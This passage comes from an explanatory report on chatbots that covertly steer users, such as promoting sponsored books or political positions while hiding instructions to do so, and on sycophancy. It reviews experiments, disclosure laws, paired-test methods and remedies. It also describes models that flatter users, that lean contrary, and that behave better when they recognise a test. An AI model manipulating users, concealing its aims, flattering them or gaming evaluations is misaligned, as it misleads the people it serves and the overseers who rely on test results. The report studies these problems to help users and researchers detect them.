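| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to promote them subtly and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

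Talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books. Only 22% of people noticed any bias when it did, and 15% when it also had instructions to hide what it was doing. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it had promoted. Few people noticed bias in the search page or the neutral chatbot either, but this is less worrying because neither had much influence to detect.

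The models rarely lied about the books. They praised sponsored books warmly and at greater length, and described the others flatly or with warnings. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot talked down the alternatives. Underselling and one-sided facts are both harder to notice than flattery.

Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots produced real conviction, because participants in every group were about equally willing to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. But participants may have been about equally happy with any of several well-liked novels. In that case, steering them from one to another would have been easy and wouldn't have changed what the book was worth to them. People choosing a pension or a cancer treatment might resist more, but they would also lose more if they didn't.

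In a 2025 experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, participants talked with an assistant about purchases or personal conflicts in which some options were better for them than others. Those whose assistant had secret instructions to manipulate them moved towards harmful options more often than those who talked to a neutral assistant. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of established psychological tactics made little further difference, so a developer with a hidden aim may not need to know much about persuasion.

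### What happens when people learn of the agenda

The warning and "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The margin of error also allows for a fall of about 12 points, so the labels may still have had a meaningful effect. Salvi and colleagues tested the labels on a new group of people about two weeks after the unlabelled version, so the comparison wasn't strictly random. The low detection score may partly reflect the question, because someone who sees an openly labelled advertisement may not call it bias.

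Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had more success with a fuller disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that aim. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including its assigned position and the order to hide its goal.

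| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

People had learned almost nothing new from the AI label. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. Participants who saw the instructions learned something they couldn't see for themselves, and the chatbot's influence on them fell by half. After the conversation, they were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them and said they had argued back more in their minds. Friestad and Wright's account of persuasion knowledge would predict this.

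The two experiments disclosed different things. Shoppers who see a "Sponsored" tag learn that somebody has paid to promote a book, but not that the chatbot will describe the other books in a way that discourages buying them. Salvi and colleagues suspect that shoppers noticed the tag but didn't apply it to the chatbot's advice. Some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The subject may also matter, because people expect shops to promote things and have less reason to resist a novel than a political campaign.

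Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure told participants the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal the aim all at once, so it isn't clear which of these reduced the chatbot's influence. The concealment may have put participants off most. A campaign that openly told people "this chatbot will try to persuade you to support the policy" might lose much less influence.

The experiment measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they ended up closer to the truth, so it doesn't show whether halving the chatbot's influence was the right amount of scepticism. An advocate's facts may be one-sided but still true and important, and someone who ignores them because of who gave them may end up with a worse opinion.

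The evidence about trust is less direct. Participants who saw the instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and felt about five points colder towards the chatbot on a 100-point scale. They were hardly angrier, but they supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot. Blaming the campaign makes sense, because it had chosen to conceal its purpose.

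At the end of the book experiment, participants learned which books had been sponsored and could change their minds about keeping theirs. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books, or roughly one in seven of those who had been keeping it, compared with 1.2 points among people who had used the search page. Learning that a chatbot's apparent advice was a sales pitch seems to bother people more than learning that a place in a list was paid for. Even so, most people who had wanted the book still wanted it, and the group that had seen warnings from the start reacted much like the others.

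These discoveries came after a few minutes of conversation, but in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked to a companion chatbot called Day for a month before they were shown the hidden goals and strategies that had guided it. During the month, participants noticed some of the steering. They sometimes felt pushed when Day kept asking about their feelings, and thought it was taking over when it abruptly changed the subject. Learning about its strategies made some of them feel more in control and left others disenchanted. The study is too small to show which reaction is more common, but it suggests that disclosure can strengthen some users' relationships with a chatbot while spoiling the relationship for others.

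Yun and colleagues recommend letting users ask about a chatbot's aims whenever they want, so that they can also choose to forget for a while that it is artificial. That might suit someone who enjoys the illusion, but it wouldn't protect a shopper who doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

### What the law makes companies disclose

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users clearly that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the companion is artificial. By default, it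 must also repeat the disclosure at least every three hours in a continuing conversation and remind the user to take a break.

These rules matter most when someone would otherwise believe that a person is writing to them. Kleinert and colleagues' participants felt closest to invented students they thought were real, and a fraudster could use that closeness to get money or secrets. A truthful label would weaken the attachment but probably not prevent it. The label is less useful to a user who already knows that her companion is a program, or to a voter who recognises a chatbot. None of the experiments described here tested reminders repeated over months of use.

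Neither rule generally requires a company to tell users what it has instructed its chatbot to get them to do. Consumer law in the EU and the United States covers part of this gap by restricting hidden advertising, so a shop that secretly paid for a chatbot's recommendations might break the law. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's Regulation 2024/900, which requires political advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but they propose applying the same approach to chatbots, with binding disclosures of purpose that outsiders can audit.

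Few organisations are likely to make such disclosures voluntarily. A campaign that reveals its chatbot's instructions can expect to persuade people less and attract more disapproval, while a rival that hides them avoids both. If only the more honest companies disclose their aims, users could also wrongly assume that the others have nothing to disclose. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* cites earlier research in which warning labels on some false news stories made the unlabelled false ones seem more accurate. Similarly, a shopper used to seeing "Sponsored" beside some recommendations may assume that nobody has paid for the others.

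## Ways to test an AI's candour when its motives cannot be checked

If a language model keeps no record of past conversations, you can give it the same essay in two new chats, changing only the author's name, and compare its answers. This can show how much the model's praise depends on whom it is talking to, but not why it praises people. You can't run the same test on a friend who has already read the essay and told you what she thinks.

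### The same essay under two names

Suppose you submit 20 essays to a chatbot, each in a new conversation, and say that you wrote them. You then submit the same 20 and say that a rival wrote them. The chatbot praises 18 (90%) when you say they are yours and 10 (50%) when you say they are your rival's. The essays are the same, so their quality can't explain the gap, and you can estimate the flattery at 40 percentage points.

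Chance could explain part of the gap. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can get praise one time and criticism the next. With only 20 essays, the margin of error is roughly 25 points either way, so the real gap could be as small as 15 points or as large as 65. It is unlikely to be zero. If nine essays were praised only when labelled as yours and one only when labelled as your rival's, a chatbot that ignored the names would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. Testing 200 essays would shrink the margin to about 8 points. Submitting the same 20 many times would average out the chatbot's randomness, but wouldn't show how it treats other essays.

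Wording can also distort the figure. "My rival wrote this" suggests that you would enjoy seeing the essay criticised, so it helps to submit the essays a third time without naming an author. If the chatbot then praises 13, about 25 of the 40 points come from favouring you and 15 from being hard on your rival. The rest of the request should stay the same, since a plea for reassurance can change the answer too. *SyPS* (2026) tests models by putting the same questions in neutral words and in others such as "I really need you to tell me my view on this is reasonable." It also helps to have someone who can't see the names decide which answers count as praise.

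A gap of zero wouldn't prove that the chatbot was candid, because it might praise all 20 essays under both names. You can guard against this by including essays whose quality you already know. Imagine that ten of the 20 are good and ten are weak, and that the praise falls like this:

| Author you named | Good essays praised | Weak essays praised | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a praised essay is good |
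|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Your rival | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 4 | 80% |

The chatbot can evidently tell good essays from weak ones, but you learn much less from its verdict when you say the essay is yours. Next time you could leave your name out.

A journalist tried a small paired test for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. The journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier and more connected, and ChatGPT agreed with "part of that". In a new conversation, the journalist said social media had made people lonelier, and ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes." ChatGPT may have shifted its answer to please the user, but one pair of answers can't rule out chance. A candid adviser who thought the evidence favoured loneliness would also have answered in much the same way. Asking the question without giving an opinion would have provided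 a baseline.

The copy also has to be fresh, with memory turned off, because a chatbot with a memory of you may identify which essays are yours whatever you tell it. Penn State describes a study in which 38 people used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and reports that personalisation during long conversations can make a chatbot more likely to agree with its user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports stark differences when a model has a memory profile of the user, and recommends letting people limit personalisation.

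### Changing how you ask

Rephrasing a question is easier than holding 40 conversations before acting on an answer. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much rephrasing helps. They took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements for or against the idea. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times, and two of these models scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

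Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Answers were more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain, with "I am convinced" doing worse than "I believe", which did worse than a plain statement. The 24-point difference is probably larger than what a user would gain by asking a question instead, because a neutral question contains no opinion for the model to agree with. Most answers weren't very sycophantic, and at least half scored 1 or less.

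The researchers also used the same statements to compare remedies for sycophancy. The table shows their published estimates, converted to odds ratios for an answer scoring above any given level of sycophancy. A ratio of 1 means no improvement.

| What happened to the user's statement | Odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| The model answered it as it stood | 1 |
| The model had instructions not to be sycophantic | 0.54 |
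| The model turned it into a question, then answered | 0.38 |
| A separate model turned it into a question first | 0.19 |

The separate model may have worked best because the model that answered never saw the user's opinion. You can get the same benefit by writing the question yourself and leaving your opinion out. The experiment used only debatable questions and one-turn conversations, so it doesn't show whether rephrasing makes answers more accurate or keeps working when a user argues back.

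A question can still reveal your opinion, as "Wouldn't antibiotics clear this up?" does. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found leading questions in about 23% of messages in which people asked chatbots about treatments. According to TechRadar, the UK institute's advice includes asking for the chatbot's view before giving your own.

Hiding your opinion seems to matter more than hiding your credentials. El Día's *Algunas inteligencias artificiales cometen errores para satisfacer al usuario* describes research in which models gave in more often to claims beginning "I believe" than to the same claims attributed to someone else, while the user's supposed expertise had less effect. But attributing your opinion to someone else helps only a little. When Dubois and colleagues had models change "I believe" to "the user believes", the odds of a more sycophantic score fell by about a fifth, whereas a plain instruction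 not to be sycophantic halved them.

When you ask a chatbot about a quarrel, you usually can't hide which side you are on. You can, however, write a second account in the first person, as the other person would tell it, and submit it in a new conversation. If the chatbot says the narrator behaved well both times, you have learned little about who was right. If it criticises the same person both times, its verdict deserves more weight, though you wrote both accounts and may have made the other person's case badly.

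### Instructions and objections

Telling a chatbot not to flatter you is easy, but it doesn't work reliably. *SWAY* (2026) asked models questions that had opposite assumptions built in and measured how far the answers followed those assumptions. An instruction not to be sycophantic left the problem unchanged or made it worse in some models, and helped least when the user sounded most committed.

A longer procedure worked better. The model was given ten worked examples and then answered five questions: what it thought given the user's assumption, what it would think given the opposite one, what general knowledge suggested, what it would say if it ignored the user's assumption, and what its final answer was. This brought sycophancy close to zero in most of the models. The procedure is roughly a paired test that the model runs on itself, so a user could try it in a single conversation.

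One model, Claude Haiku, overcorrected for sycophancy and began to lean away from whatever the user assumed. Such a model is no more candid than a flatterer, because its answer still depends on the user's opinion. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) points out that many sycophancy tests treat zero as the best possible score and can't show when a model leans away from the user's view. A developer using such a test might mistake a contrary model for an honest one.

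An instruction can also make a model stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) includes one that tells models not to change an answer "merely because the user pushes back". That is good advice if the user has only repeated an objection, but a candid adviser should respond to a good argument by changing its mind. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that efforts to reduce sycophancy can weaken this ability. To check for this, you could object to ten correct answers without giving a reason, and correct ten wrong answers with proof. The model should keep all ten correct answers and change all ten wrong ones. A model that changes all twenty gives in too easily, and one that changes none is too stubborn, so neither is useful as an adviser.

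The same test applies to new remedies in the news. In October, Coirault (2026) reported in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?* that researchers had curbed chatbots' habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The paper behind the report, by de la Loza and Madisetti, appeared in *ACM AI Letters* on 30 September. Before relying on any such remedy, a user would want to know whether the model still agrees with people who are right.

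If you ask a chatbot for the three worst faults in your essay, it will probably find three, even if the essay is very good. The number of objections therefore isn't evidence of the essay's quality, but you can judge the objections themselves. You could also remove a step from your argument and see whether the chatbot points out the gap in a new conversation. If it makes the same general complaints about pace and structure as before, it may not be responding to the essay at all.

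People also have to listen to the objections. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes an experiment at the University of Michigan in which 482 adults made a choice about a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who cheated. They became more confident when a chatbot agreed with their reasoning, but not significantly less confident when it disagreed. The dilemmas had no right answer, so staying confident wasn't necessarily a mistake. Still, someone who accepts support and ignores criticism will become more confident even if the chatbot gives her equal amounts of both. People may take objections more seriously when they ask for them, but this experiment didn't test that.

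### Warnings and training

A warning could help people who would never think to test a chatbot. The best evidence about warnings specific to flattery comes from a simulation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates her beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule while talking to a chatbot that sometimes picks its replies to suit her opinion. She can become almost certain of something false. This happened less often to simulated users who knew the chatbot might flatter them, and to those whose chatbot stated only facts. But once about a fifth of the replies were sycophantic, it happened significantly more often to users with both protections than to users of an impartial chatbot.

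This seems to be because selected facts are hard to recognise as flattery. Suppose there are ten facts about your business plan, five encouraging and five discouraging. A chatbot that mentions three encouraging ones hasn't said anything false, and an impartial chatbot that picked three facts at random would do the same one time in 12. You may suspect the chatbot is being selective, but you can't be sure. The Decoder likewise reports that informed users remained vulnerable, especially to chatbots that selected true information.

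Real people might do worse than the simulated users, who never forgot the warning or made arithmetic errors. They might also do better, since they can close the chat and ask someone else. A trial would have to measure more than whether the warning made people suspicious. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 70 are right.

| Users | Right answers they accept | Wrong answers they accept |
|---|---|---|
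| Accept everything | 70 | 30 |
| Had a general warning and now reject half the answers at random | 35 | 15 |
| Had training in what to check | 60 | 10 |

The general warning prevents 15 mistakes but leads people to reject 35 good answers, while the imaginary training prevents 20 mistakes and leads them to reject only 10 good answers. Both programmes would look successful if researchers reported only how many wrong answers people accepted.

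In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, seeing a chatbot's instructions halved its influence on people, which suggests that they can use specific information about a chatbot's aims. But when a model learns to flatter by accident in training, there is no instruction to show them. A warning would have to describe what the model does, for example that it praises 18 out of 20 essays when users say they wrote them, but only 10 out of 20 when users say a rival did.

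### What developers publish and test

Only developers can run some checks, but anyone can read the rules that some of them publish for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users, and the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 rules out even white lies. Users can learn from these documents what each company says it wants, and critics can hold the company to it. The documents don't show that training produced a model that follows them.

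Developers can test their models for sycophancy, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update. But the scores depend on which model grades the answers. In Dubois and colleagues' study, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-5 as the grader raised sycophancy scores nearly as much as testing GPT-4o instead of GPT-5. Answers about hobbies and relationships were also more sycophantic than answers about medicine and mental health, so a company that tested only medical questions could report a low score for a model that flatters people about their hobbies.

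Outside evaluators have less reason than the company does to choose a convenient test, but without special access they can only question the finished product, much as a user can. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company might be able to read a model's instructions and see what its training rewarded, which is the best evidence of the company's motives. Their usefulness depends largely on what the companies let them see and publish. Because the essay was about the pace of AI development, the evaluators may spend little time on flattery.

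Any of these tests can mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises one. Suppose a model flatters users in 40% of ordinary conversations but only 5% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will measure a flattery rate of 12%. Training on test-like questions could cause this without any plotting by the model, by teaching it good behaviour that doesn't carry over to ordinary questions. Like the patient enemy in Sobel's model, it would have a good record that is weak evidence of how it behaves when the stakes are real. Evaluators can make their tests more like real conversations and see whether the score changes. A test that uses your own essays, submitted as you normally would, is already fairly realistic.

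### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes while it produces an answer. One tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that weighs these numbers to predict whether an answer has some feature, such as flattery. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* applied probes to the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. In outline:

adjusted score = original score − penalty × probe's estimate of sycophancy

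Using the adjusted scores reduced sycophancy in several open models. But training on these scores rewards a model for avoiding whatever the probe detects, so it might learn a kind of flattery that the probe misses. Customers face the same problem with salespeople who are taught to mention a product's flaw.

Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes an October 2026 study in which four researchers found distinct internal representations in AI models for flattery, agreeing to please and agreeing with good reason. They could strengthen or weaken each one without much effect on the other two. If this holds for commercial models, developers could reduce flattery without making models contrary.

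Researchers can still misinterpret what a representation means. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) lists one feature that was originally labelled as the assistant confirming that it had understood. The revised label describes finding a flaw in the user's premise to justify not complying, which is nearly the opposite. Even a correct label identifies only what a model is doing, not why its developer allowed it. Most users can't look inside a commercial model, so they have to trust whoever reports the result.

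### Trust that matches reliability

None of these checks reveals a motive beyond doubt, but users often don't need to know the motive. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that trust in AI systems as sources of knowledge should rest on properties people can verify: demonstrated competence, openness to being proved wrong, and good conduct in handling knowledge. It also argues that a system's answers can deserve belief if they are reliably accurate, whether or not the system understands them. In this report's terms, believing answers on that basis is closer to reliance than to trust, because it doesn't depend on goodwill.

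The aim is to rely on a chatbot as much as its record justifies, and the record may differ from task to task. Suppose a writer looks up 50 of a chatbot's factual claims and finds 45 are right. She also shows an editor 20 drafts the chatbot praised, and the editor likes 11. She should be about 90% confident in similar factual claims but only 55% confident in the praise. If she is 70% confident in both, her average confidence is about right, but she checks facts she could have accepted and sends out drafts she should have revised.

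Her figures are rough, especially the one based on 20 drafts, and the editor has his own tastes. The figures also apply only to the model she tested. A company can change a chatbot without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so she would benefit from keeping a few of her paired essays and resubmitting them after an update.
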